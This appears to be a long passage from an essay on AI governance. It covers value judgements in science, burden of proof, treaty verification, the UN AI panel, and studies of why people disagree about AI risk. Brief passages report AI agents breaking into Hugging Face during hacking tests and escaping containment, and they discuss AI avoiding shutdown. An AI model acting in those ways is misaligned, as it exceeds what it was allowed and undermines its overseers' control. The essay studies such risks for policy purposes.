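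A better answer is that Douglas's point about the rat livers applies to probabilities too, because a scientist has to classify the slides before she can calculate anything from them. Another is that advisers have to simplify. Katie Steele, in *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments*, accepts that Rudner's argument had flaws but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments. An adviser may have to fit complicated and vague beliefs into a few standard phrases such as "likely" and "very likely". If her belief falls between two of them, she has to choose which way to risk misleading people.

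Philosophers still disagree about whether the replies to Jeffrey succeed. Henschen (2021), in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, thinks that Douglas and others have failed to refute Jeffrey. He thinks they have also failed to refute Isaac Levi's objection that Rudner confused deciding what to believe with deciding how to act.

Jeffrey's advice seems good for AI governance, though incomplete. The rule for weighing a regime follows it, since q, d and s are probabilities and each person then applies her own weights. A government can do more with an estimated 5% chance of disaster than with a report that scientists do or don't consider the system safe. But there have been no AI takeovers from which to calculate a rate, so the estimate depends heavily on the forecaster's choices about which evidence is relevant and how to interpret it. Governments should ask about those choices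 as well as the number.

### Who has to prove what

The Future of Life Institute wants to prohibit superintelligence until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it can be developed safely. This puts the burden of proof on developers. Before agreeing, each scientist would also have to decide how safe is safe enough, which Jeffrey said scientists shouldn't do. If scientists are more cautious than the public, the ban will last longer than the public would choose. The institute could avoid this by asking scientists for the probability of disaster and letting the public decide what probability is acceptable.

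Opponents of regulation often say that governments should have to show that AI is harmful before restricting it. Suppose supporters of a ban on superintelligence would lift it only if the chance of catastrophe fell below 0.1%, and opponents would accept a ban only if that chance rose above 50%. If everyone agrees that the chance is 5%, neither condition is met, and whether superintelligence is permitted depends entirely on which side has the burden of proof.

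A true statement can easily hide a choice about the burden of proof. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), Yoshua Bengio said that science can't currently guarantee that more capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm. This is correct, but science also can't guarantee that it will. Bengio's statement is a reason to hold back only for someone who already thinks developers should have to give strong assurance of safety.

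People can also divide the burden of proof. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how several companies could not rule out in 2025 that new models would help novices develop biological weapons. The companies released the models with extra safeguards. They therefore required proof of safety before leaving out the safeguards, but not before releasing the models.

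The choice of burden of proof depends partly on facts, such as how quickly evidence of harm would appear and whether people could still do anything about the harm by then. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may get stuck with rules that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. As Carvão and colleagues note, David Collingridge described a similar problem in 1980. When a technology is new, people can still change its course but don't know what it will do, and by the time they know, it has become hard to change. Waiting for proof of harm is a bad policy on almost any values if AI does its worst damage suddenly and permanently, but it is much more reasonable if the damage builds up slowly and people can undo it.

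### Words that describe and judge

Regulators who agree on a standard of proof still have to say what they want proved, and words like "safe" make this harder. Philosophers call such words "thick" because they both describe and evaluate. In *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy*, Hilary Putnam used the example of "cruel". A historian can say that a king's cruelty caused revolts, which looks like an ordinary factual explanation. But someone who calls a child's teacher very cruel has criticized him without needing to add that he is a bad teacher.

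Putnam thought the word "cruel" can't be split into a fact (he causes great suffering) and a judgement (that is bad). Before anaesthetics, surgeons caused terrible pain without being cruel, and someone can be very cruel without causing any obvious pain. We can't tell which actions are cruel unless we understand what is wrong with cruelty. Putnam also argued that science depends on values of its own, since scientists prefer simple, coherent theories. He concluded that there is no sharp, general division between facts and values, though he accepted that distinguishing them can be useful for particular purposes.

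In *From Thick to Thin* (2009), Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka defended a way of splitting thick words into factual and evaluative parts. On their view, a thick word can mean, roughly, that something is good or bad because it has certain features of a general kind, without specifying exactly which. "Cruel" might then mean "wrong because of something about how it treats a victim's suffering". People would have to use their values to complete the list of features, which would explain why no purely factual list captures the word. But they could still disagree separately about what somebody did and whether it was wrong.

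This modest distinction gives negotiators most of what they need. "Safe" is the easiest case. In *Of Acceptable Risk* (1976), William Lowrance wrote that a thing is safe if people judge its risks to be acceptable. Two governments that disagree about whether a model is safe can therefore ask how likely the model is to cause each kind of harm, and then how much of each they would accept.

"Loss of control" describes a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, but it also implies that something has gone wrong. Suppose an AI runs a country's power grid so well that switching it off would cause a disaster. Some people would call that loss of control, and others would call it good engineering. The phrase also doesn't specify who had control before. A minister in a country without frontier AI might say that his people never had control, and that the phrase mainly describes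 the fears of the US and Chinese governments.

"Catastrophe" can hide a value judgement even after someone has defined it. If the definition includes a drastic loss of humanity's prospects, people still have to decide which prospects matter. If a well-meaning AI took over and made everyone rich, some people would call it a triumph, while others, who think humanity should govern itself, might call it a catastrophe. Two such people could give very different probabilities of catastrophe even if they expected exactly the same future.

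A treaty can avoid some of these problems by replacing a thick word with a measurement. Inspectors can agree more easily on whether a training run used more than 10²⁶ operations than on whether it was "unsafe". Negotiators then make the value judgement once, in the open, when they choose the threshold. The disadvantage is that a measurement can become a poor proxy for what people cared about, as this one may when algorithms improve.

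### Adequate and effective verification

How likely inspectors are to catch a violation is a factual question, even if it is hard to answer, but whether that likelihood is high enough is partly a question of values. American officials argued about this for about twenty years during the Cold War.

The Nixon administration said that verification of nuclear agreements had to be "adequate". No agreement could be perfectly verifiable, so the test was whether the United States would notice, in time to respond, any cheating large enough to threaten its security. The Carter administration defended the SALT II treaty of 1979 by the same standard. Ronald Reagan's officials thought this too lax and demanded "effective" verification. But Reagan's adviser Paul Nitze told senators in 1988 that "effective" meant detecting any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side its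 benefit, which is almost the same test.

The deeper disagreement was about violations that weren't militarily significant. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards, and this one was far inland. Americans disagreed about how much this mattered. Some thought one badly placed radar made little difference to the nuclear balance. Others thought a deliberate breach mattered whatever its military value, because it showed that the Soviet Union didn't keep its word. The Soviet foreign minister admitted in 1989 that the radar broke the treaty.

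An AI treaty would raise the same questions. Suppose a forbidden training run at a hidden site takes nine and a half months, and inspectors have a 20% chance of finding the site each month. They would have an 88% chance of finding it before the run finished. Two ministers could accept this figure and still disagree about whether a 12% chance of missing the site is tolerable. They should first ask what the cheat could do with the resulting model, which is a factual question. If they agree that it would put the cheat six months ahead, they still have to decide how much risk of falling six months behind is worth taking for a treaty that restrains everyone else. Someone who sees AI mainly as a contest with a rival will probably accept less of this risk than someone who mainly fears the race itself.

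Inspectors can also wrongly suspect data centres that follow the rules. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of 1,300 large data centres each year, inspectors would wrongly suspect about 13. Making the detector less sensitive would reduce the false accusations but miss more cheats. This trade-off is another example of inductive risk, and the engineers who set the detector's sensitivity would be making a political choice unless someone else made it for them.

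### Values that shape beliefs

People need values to decide how to act on uncertain facts or how to describe them. Values can also affect what people believe in the first place, which is harder to notice.

In *Solution Aversion* (2014), Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay tested whether people doubt a problem more when they dislike the proposed solution. In one experiment, Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century. Some then read about government regulation as the solution, and others read about free-market solutions such as green technology. Among Republicans, 22% agreed that temperatures would rise at least that much when the solution was regulation, and 55% agreed when it was the free market. The solution made no difference to Democrats' answers. But in another experiment, on violent home break-ins, supporters of gun control played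 down the problem when the proposed solution was looser gun laws.

The size of the climate problem doesn't depend on which solution someone proposes, so the Republicans' answers shouldn't have changed. A more innocent explanation is that people may have taken a scientific claim paired with a call for regulation as political advocacy, and so trusted it less.

The legal scholar Dan Kahan has studied a broader tendency, which he calls cultural cognition, to form beliefs about risks that fit the values of the groups people belong to. In *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (2011), Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman showed 1,500 American adults descriptions of fictional scientists with excellent credentials and asked whether each was really an expert. When the scientist said that climate change was a proven danger, individualists were over 70 percentage points less likely than egalitarians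 to call him an expert. When he said the evidence was unsettled, egalitarians were over 50 points less likely than individualists to call him one. If people judge AI researchers the same way, they could all agree to wait for a scientific consensus and then disagree about whether one exists.

Kahan's best-known finding is less secure. He and his colleagues gave 1,111 Americans a table of numbers, described either as results from a skin cream trial or as the effects of a ban on carrying concealed handguns, and asked what it showed. In the gun version, people who were bad with numbers were 25 percentage points more likely to get the right answer when it suited their politics. Among people who were good with numbers, the gap was 45 points, which suggested that they were using their skill to defend their side. But Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability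 and politically motivated reasoning in a large, representative American sample. So there is little reason to assume that experts are more prone to this bias than other people, though they may not be less prone either.

Even the studies of expertise don't clearly show that values distort beliefs. Someone who already has good reasons to think climate change is dangerous also has a reason to doubt a scientist who denies it. As Tappin, Pennycook and Rand argued in 2020, such experiments often can't separate the effect of people's political loyalties from that of their prior beliefs.

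It is similarly hard to tell why beliefs and values go together in arguments about AI. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three influential texts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk, expects misaligned superintelligence to wipe out humanity and wants an international halt or strict controls. The investor Marc Andreessen believes that technology can solve every material problem and opposes regulation. The Distributed AI Research Institute concentrates on harm to marginalized communities and wants people to be free to refuse harmful systems. In each text, the factual claims support the policy. The writers' values may have shaped their beliefs, but people who choose a policy because of the facts will also hold beliefs that support it. The paper covers only one text from each source, and manifestos usually leave out their writers'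 doubts. Other people hold views that fit together less neatly. Amodei, for example, fears AI but opposes a pause.

If values do shape beliefs, the swap test becomes less reliable. It changes someone's values while keeping her beliefs fixed, but in reality her beliefs might change too. Doug opposes the regime because of both his beliefs and his values. He might have started out like Carol, who shares Ann's beliefs but greatly fears abuse of power, and then come to doubt that a regime would help because he hated the idea of one. If so, Ann could show him evidence for years without much effect.

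One can check for this by borrowing Campbell and Kay's method. Ann could ask Doug how dangerous AI would be if nobody regulated it, once after describing a world inspectorate and once after describing a solution he likes better, such as compulsory insurance for AI companies. The danger without regulation is the same in both cases, so if Doug's estimate rises when he hears about insurance, his dislike of the inspectorate probably lowered his first estimate. Supporters of a regime should take the same test, since someone who has always wanted stronger world government may find AI more frightening when it seems to require one.

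### Scientific panels and political meetings

Governments have tried to separate facts from values by assigning them to different people. More than 100 experts helped produce the International AI Safety Report, whose second edition came out in February 2026. Over 30 countries and international organizations nominated advisers, but the writers, led by Bengio, had full discretion over the content. The report makes no specific policy recommendations and describes the risks of acting too early and too late without judging which is worse. This is consistent with Jeffrey's view that scientists should leave such judgments to decision-makers.

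The United Nations has gone further and created two bodies. The 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses the evidence, and governments discuss what to do about it at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Panel published its first report on 1 July 2026, and the first Dialogue began in Geneva five days later. Bengio, who co-chairs the Panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, said at the launch that truth and preferences are "two different kinds of objects" and that mixing them distorts the truth. He cited the political wrangling over the UN climate panel's summaries as a partial example, according to the United Nations transcript.

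The co-chairs mostly avoided recommending policies. When a reporter asked why the Panel hadn't recommended an international body to test new models before release, both declined to answer, and Bengio said that recommendations would politicize their work. But Ressa told reporters that the most urgent change in governance was to regulate the systems that spread and target content instead of policing individual posts. She called this the report's "strongest directional claim". The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) itself calls regular talks between developers, governments and scientists "critical", and a UN-based platform "one promising option" for hosting them.

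Some of these statements are more factual than they look. "Governments that want independent evidence will need independent testers" is a causal claim, and a scientist can make it without saying that governments ought to want the evidence. But the words "urgent" and "critical" imply that some aims matter more than others. The Panel admits that evidence about whether existing governance instruments work "remains thin", so it has little scientific basis for preferring particular ones.

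António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, was much less restrained at the same launch, telling governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). As a political leader he is entitled to say this, but it doesn't follow from the Panel's findings alone. He also had to decide that acting too late would be worse than acting too early. Many people will have heard his conclusion and the Panel's evidence as a single message.

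Values also entered the report through choices that nobody would call recommendations. Ressa said the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation, so the report was "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". This is a standard of proof, and it makes the Panel more likely to leave out a real danger than to announce a false one. A government that fears a missed danger more than a false alarm would also want to know what a worried minority of the members thought. In February, Britain's representative had urged the Panel to publish its procedures for using evidence and handling differences of opinion, which would help with this. Rudner would probably have approved, since he thought scientists become more objective by being precise about the value judgements they make.

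The choice of topics also affects which dangers governments hear about. The UN's resolution bars the Panel from considering military uses of AI, although fear of a rival's military advantage may be the main reason the great powers hesitate to slow down. Bengio and colleagues narrowed their 2026 report to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and dropped some subjects they had covered in 2025, including bias, privacy and copyright. Both choices are nonetheless compatible with the value-free ideal as Hoyningen-Huene describes it.

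Even the Panel's definition of AI has drawn a political objection. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, criticizes the Panel for defining AI without mentioning the people who design and train it. In 2019 the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, had defined AI systems as pursuing "human-defined objectives". The Panel wrote of machine systems that "perceive, learn and act". Both descriptions can be true of the same system, but Salvaggio thinks that policies based on the second will make it easier to overlook who is responsible. This forecast may overstate how much lawmakers rely on a definition. As Salvaggio acknowledges, the Panel states elsewhere in its report that harm comes mainly from decisions about design and deployment.

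Separating facts from values hasn't persuaded the United States, which declined to back the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report. In February it also forced a vote on the Panel's membership and lost by 117 to 2, with only Paraguay voting with it. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, the American representative objected on grounds of sovereignty and called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. The objection is to who does the assessing, so the Panel can't answer it by being more careful about the evidence.

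The Dialogue hasn't produced agreement on what to do either. Its first co-chairs reported in September that governments still differ over the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), their successors will hold a second Dialogue in New York in May 2027 and must try to get governments to agree on priority areas before a UN review that September. The Panel can use its next annual report to estimate how likely various harms are, but governments will still have to decide which matter most.

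## What studies of real AI disputes have found

A scientific panel can help governments more when they disagree about the facts than when they accept the same facts but want different things, so it is useful to know which kind of disagreement is more common. Two studies have examined this question in real disputes about AI. One used language models to compare podcast guests' arguments, and the other paid forecasters to argue with each other for eight weeks. Both found that people disagreed mainly about how AI will develop and what it will do. However, both studied disputes over whether AI is dangerous, and their findings may not apply to disputes over what governments should do about it.

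### Arguments on a podcast

Koçak and colleagues applied their five kinds of premise to the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews, many with AI researchers and technology executives. They first released the study in December 2025, and their September 2026 revision covers episodes up to March 2026. Two language models independently broke down each guest's statements about AI's risks into conclusions and premises. A third model compared their work and made the final decision. This produced 1,943 conclusions, 209 of them about existential risk.

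The researchers then paired the optimistic conclusions about existential risk with the pessimistic ones, whether or not the two guests had ever met. In 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs, the models judged that nobody could consistently hold both conclusions. They looked for the clashing premises in each of these pairs and picked out the root disagreements, meaning those that don't depend on any other disagreement. The table compares the kinds of premise the guests used with the kinds they disagreed about, averaged over the pairs in which the models found a clash.

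| Kind of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluations | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Definitions account for the small remainder. The guests discussed present facts more than anything else, but disagreed about them only half as often as expected given how much they discussed them. They also disagreed about evaluations less often than expected.

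One of the pairs was Yann LeCun, who thinks people have overstated the risk of catastrophe, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can keep superintelligence under control permanently. The models found three root disagreements between them: whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether good AIs could contain the damage from bad ones, and whether the history of people finding countermeasures to new technologies is any guide to a risk that allows no second chance. Four narrower disagreements, including one over whether better AI is also safer AI, all depended on the question of gradual progress. Both men treated human extinction as unacceptable.

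Values seemed to matter more in arguments about AI companions. Evaluations made up 33.4% of the disagreements there, compared with 25.6% of the premises, and definitions also caused more disagreement than expected. But the study had only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions on this subject, and neither difference was statistically significant. Causal claims were still the most common root of disagreement. The clearest value disagreement is between Eugenia Kuyda, who makes AI companions, and the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman. Kuyda said that AI conversation measurably reduces loneliness. Huberman didn't dispute the measurements, but thought real human company was better.

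Human checks of these results were limited. Two doctoral students reviewed 200 chains of reasoning that the models had extracted from 30 summaries. They found nothing invented and accepted 196 of the chains without reservation. But language models had also written the summaries, and the students didn't check how the models classified the disagreements. When the two models found the same clash in the existential-risk debate, they classified it the same way about 85% of the time. That is probably enough agreement to trust that causal disagreements outnumbered evaluative ones, but not to rely on the exact figures.

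A bigger worry is that people often don't state their values. The guests left 42.5% of their evaluative premises unstated, compared with about 5% of their forecasts, and the models had to infer the missing premises from the rest of the argument. Koçak and colleagues argue that this step avoids mistaking silence for agreement. It helps, but the method records a disagreement only when two people make incompatible claims. If LeCun would accept a 1% risk of extinction in return for a cure for ageing and Yampolskiy wouldn't accept even a 0.01% risk, both could still call extinction unacceptable, and the method would record no disagreement. It can therefore easily miss disagreements about how much something matters, which include most of the value disagreements that could decide someone's view of an AI regime.

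The study also has no separate category for disagreements about what counts as good evidence. For example, the investor Marc Andreessen argued on the podcast that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. The models labelled this premise an evaluation, but it is a standard of proof, and someone could reject it while still agreeing with him about what would be good or bad for humanity.

### Eight weeks of argument

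Standards of proof mattered a good deal in the other study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. It describes an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the collaboration in April and May 2023, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published an article on it in 2025. The institute recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI: 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were worried about AI, mostly safety researchers or other specialists.

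The participants read background material, wrote forecasts and debated online. Every two weeks, each had a video call with an opponent in which both tried to summarize the other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse that would keep the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

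Over eight weeks, the median estimate fell from 25% to 20% among the worried participants and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics. This slight convergence wasn't all due to the arguments. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take the risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown now seemed more likely. These participants may not be as hopeful now that the US government has rejected global control of AI.

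Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain much of the gap between the worried participants and the sceptics, since each side could list the other's best arguments roughly as its opponents would have put them. Both groups also thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work. They disagreed about how soon AI would leave people far behind, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The worried participants' median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

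Much of the disagreement was about timing. When the institute asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of severe harms, the worried group's median estimate was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. These harms included extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in human well-being to below 4 out of 10. The wider range of harms probably didn't close the gap by itself, because the medians were still 32% and 1% when the question was whether AI would kill more than 60% of people within a five-year period before 2100.

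The participants also looked for cruxes that would be settled by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would conclude that, outside the laboratory, AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to reduce the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, or by about 5%. The expected effect was small partly because the median sceptic put the chance of a yes at only 1%, and a yes would have raised her estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 0.1% to just 1%. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that a single question is unlikely to bring together people who disagree this much, because if such a question existed they would probably disagree less already.

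For each group, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics would have learned most if other superforecasters became more worried, and the worried group if well-known safety researchers became less worried. It is sensible to pay attention when a superforecaster changes their mind, because the change could reflect new evidence, but the two groups would have trusted different people to interpret that evidence.

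The worried participants also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted to see AI do something dangerous first. A reader of the institute's summary suggested that this difference may come from the positions each side was defending rather than from temperament. A sceptic can point out that nothing like the predicted danger has ever happened, but anyone who predicts a break with the past needs a theory of why it will come. Another reader replied that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them. Neither disagreement is about what would be good for humanity, and it is hard to see what evidence about AI would settle either.

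Some of what the participants thought unlikely has happened since 2023. AI has solved novel mathematical problems, which the median sceptic had given a 20% chance of happening by 2030 and the median worried participant 10%. But this shouldn't have brought the two groups much closer. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of catastrophe was 0.12% if AI solved such problems and 0.10% if it didn't. The worried group's was 20% if AI solved them and about 24% if it didn't.

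The break-in at Hugging Face is closer to the demonstration the sceptics wanted, although breaking into a company is not the same as surviving and spreading in the outside world. Most of the questions don't resolve until 2030.

### From danger to policy

Koçak and colleagues cite the adversarial collaboration to support their own finding. They argue that participants had every opportunity to reveal unstated values during such a long exchange, yet still turned out to disagree about causes and forecasts. But the institute had asked participants for the probability of a catastrophe, and how much someone values liberty doesn't affect whether AI will kill everyone. A study of that question should find mostly factual disagreement even if its participants have completely different values.

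The two studies show that people who argue about whether AI is dangerous are probably not arguing about values, but neither can show that values matter little to governance. They mostly concern p, the chance of catastrophe without a regime, which cancels out of the rule for weighing one. They contain little evidence about whether states would comply, and almost none about how much people value freedom, the benefits of AI or the lives of future generations.

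One of the 2023 questions came close to asking about policy. The institute asked how likely a catastrophe would be if, by 2030, states enforced an international agreement to stop research on AI capabilities for at least six months. The worried group's median was 9% with a pause and about 22% without one. The sceptics' medians were 0.09% with a pause and 0.10% without one. If we treat these differences as d, the median worried participant thought a pause would lower the risk by almost 13 percentage points, and the median sceptic thought it would lower the risk by 0.01 points.

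Suppose both participants had Ann's values and were certain that the pause would work. The worried participant would put its benefit at nearly 13 and the sceptic at 0.01, against costs of 1.5 for both. They would disagree about the pause only because they disagreed about the facts. But with the same forecasts, the sceptic would support the pause if she thought catastrophe was more than 15,000 times as bad as the certain costs, instead of 100 times. If Ann's figure counts only the 8 billion people alive today, someone who gave equal weight to about 1.2 trillion lives would reach that threshold.

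This calculation is only an illustration. Participants were meant to spend about ten minutes on the question, and Rosenberg and colleagues think most of them weren't trying to isolate the effect of the pause. A world that agrees on a pause is probably more careful in other ways too, so some of those 13 points may not be due to the pause.

One of the sceptics thought that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance, because both were far too high. If many sceptics agree, the difference in risk estimates that took up eight weeks of argument may matter less to governments than it seems.

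The podcast study contains one pair who argued about policy. Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio both expected AI to eliminate jobs. Two of their four root disagreements were causal, about whether the gains would be widely shared and whether the problem would correct itself. The other two were about values. They disagreed about whether the change was desirable given the harm to social stability, and whether something that is good on average can still call for urgent action. Value disagreements made up only 6.7% of the roots in the jobs debate as a whole, but most of that debate was about what would happen to jobs, whereas Dalio was asking for a plan.

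### Friedman's claim about economics

Economists have argued for much longer about whether policy disputes rest on facts or values. Milton Friedman made the best-known claim in his 1953 essay *The Methodology of Positive Economics*. He thought that disinterested citizens in the West, and especially in the United States, disagreed about economic policy mainly because they predicted different consequences, and that progress in economics could in principle resolve these disagreements. His example was the minimum wage. He thought both sides wanted poor people to earn a decent living, but supporters predicted that a legal minimum would reduce poverty, while opponents predicted that it would put people out of work.

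Victor Fuchs, Alan Krueger and James Poterba published a test of this idea in 1998. They surveyed specialists in labour economics and public finance at 40 leading American research universities. The economists gave their opinions of policy proposals and their best estimates of the relevant numbers, such as how much a higher minimum wage reduces teenage employment. They also answered questions about their values, such as how far the government should redistribute income and how to weigh efficiency against equality. Their policy positions were more closely related to their values than to their estimates.

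This counts against Friedman, because these people knew the evidence well and could be expected to care about it, but it doesn't completely refute him. A policy has many effects, and an economist who opposes it may be thinking of one that the survey didn't ask about. Also, saying that one favours redistribution is already close to supporting a redistributive policy, which gave the questions about values an advantage. Finally, Friedman was talking about citizens, and economists may disagree for different reasons.

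The comparison shows that the research on AI lacks questions about values. If Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba had asked economists only how many jobs a higher minimum wage would destroy, they would have found that the estimates differed widely. They might then have concluded that the dispute was factual, and they would have missed its connection with values.

### Surveys of experts and the public

Some recent surveys of opinion about AI ask about policy or values, but few ask about both. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of belief. Some experts saw AI as a tool that people can control, and tended to want AI that outperforms humans sooner. Others saw it as a potential agent that people may not be able to control, and tended to want more caution. Experts who wanted such AI soon were much more likely than those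 who wanted nobody ever to build it to agree that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. This fits Friedman's view, since beliefs and policy preferences went together. But the survey didn't measure how much risk people would accept or how much they cared about the benefits, so we can't tell from it whether values would have predicted their preferences better than beliefs did. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied.

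Flanders and Nungsari (2026), in *Conditional Values*, used a much larger survey that covered values but not opinions about rules. They sorted 40,960 people from 24 countries into eleven groups by general values and social position, leaving out their opinions of AI. The share who thought AI was good for humanity ranged only from 49% to 62% across the groups, and most of the disagreement was between people in the same group. The best single predictor of a favourable view was optimism about science and technology in general, which is probably part belief and part value. A person's general values and social position are therefore a fairly weak guide to her view of AI, and presumably a weaker one to her view of a treaty.

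Lundgren and Tallberg's survey (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, comes closest to the dispute over an AI regime. In December 2025 they showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, in policing and in war. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, came from governments or technology firms, and applied nationally or internationally. People chose the safety proposals about 12 percentage points more often than the innovation ones, and the other two features mattered about a quarter as much. Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international rules. Chinese respondents preferred national ones, and Americans had no clear preference.

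Lundgren and Tallberg had first asked people whether AI was more of an opportunity or a risk, and whether their country should cooperate on global problems even at some cost to its sovereignty. People who saw AI as a risk preferred safety over innovation more strongly, but their view of the risk made less difference to whether they wanted national or international rules. Those who would give up some sovereignty preferred international rules more strongly. Left-right ideology made no difference to either choice. So people's fear of AI seems to affect mainly what they want the rules to do, while their attitude to sovereignty seems to affect where they want the rules to apply. If that is right, persuading people that AI is dangerous might increase their support for strict rules without increasing their support for a treaty by much.

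There are reasons to treat these results with caution. The question about sovereignty doesn't show whether someone is willing to give it up because she values it little or because she believes that cooperation works. It is also close to asking whether she likes international rules. The question about risk also mixes beliefs with values, since whether AI is an "opportunity" depends partly on what one hopes for. Lundgren and Tallberg varied the proposals at random but couldn't do the same with people's attitudes, so the links between attitudes and choices may not be causal. Finally, a proposal to regulate AI "at the international level" could mean anything from shared standards for office software to inspectors in data centres.

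A better survey would ask about facts and values separately for an AI treaty, as Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba did for the minimum wage. It would describe one treaty regime in detail and ask people how likely it is to work, how much danger it would remove and how likely someone is to abuse it. It would also ask how bad they think each outcome would be, and whether they support the regime. Researchers could use the answers to run the swap test on thousands of people.

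## Which disagreements more evidence could settle

Even if a survey using the swap test on thousands of people found that most disagree about an AI treaty for factual reasons, evidence might not settle the disagreement in time. Whether a treaty signed next year would still be working in 2060 is a factual question, but governments would have to decide whether to sign it decades before they knew the answer.

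### Four conditions

Evidence can settle a disagreement in time for a decision only if:

1. the two sides expect different results from some observation,
2. someone can make that observation before the decision,
3. making it isn't too dangerous, and
4. both sides would accept the result.

Predictions on which the two sides differ are surprisingly hard to find. Patel reports that Erdil predicts that by next year AIs will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, so he presumably expects both of these things too. If they happen, they will provide little evidence about which man is right.

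People also disagree about what to measure. Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, objected that finding measures of progress that AI can't game is most of the work of building general AI. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) suggested timing how long an AI takes to master a game it has never seen, and testing whether an AI that had read nothing written after 1700 could work out general relativity.

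Evidence can arrive too late to inform policy. By the end of 2027 everyone will know whether Kokotajlo was right about superintelligence, but a government that waited until then would have lost its chance to act on his warning.

Gathering the evidence that would settle a disagreement may also be dangerous. The most direct way to learn whether people can control superintelligence is to build it. Weaker systems are safer to study but less informative. Amodei thinks that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could learn so little from the models of the time. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", but they are also riskier to experiment on. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack.

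Even a safe and timely test can't settle a disagreement if one side rejects the result. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators need expertise and independence, among other things, and shouldn't own shares in the company they assess. But according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it and admits that pooled or government funding would be better. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has questioned METR's independence too.

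METR took no payment for investigating the break-in, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), but the report states that it notes any removal important to its conclusions. METR also admits that it made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in, but it stands by its findings. An American reader may well find this good enough, but a Chinese official would have more reason to doubt an American evaluator's report on an American company.

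People can also accept a test and then change it after seeing the result. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago, he and other sceptical computer scientists would have said they would start to panic when AI agents escaped containment and hacked websites, and AI solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. Both have now happened. He complains about people who respond to each new event by naming something else that AI hasn't done yet. They may sometimes be right, because a test can turn out to measure less than people thought, as chess did. But it is hard to tell an honest revision from an excuse unless people write down beforehand which result would change their minds, and by how much.

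### What a trial inspection would be worth

The value of information is how much someone can expect, before seeing a piece of evidence, that it will improve her decision. Suppose Grace has Ann's values and thinks that a working regime would cut the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points. The regime's benefit to her is then 10 × q, against costs of 1.5. She thinks there is a 30% chance that inspectors could find hidden training runs, which would make q 0.4, and a 70% chance that they couldn't, which would make it 0.02. Her overall q is therefore 0.134, which makes the benefit 1.34. Because this is less than the costs, she opposes the regime.

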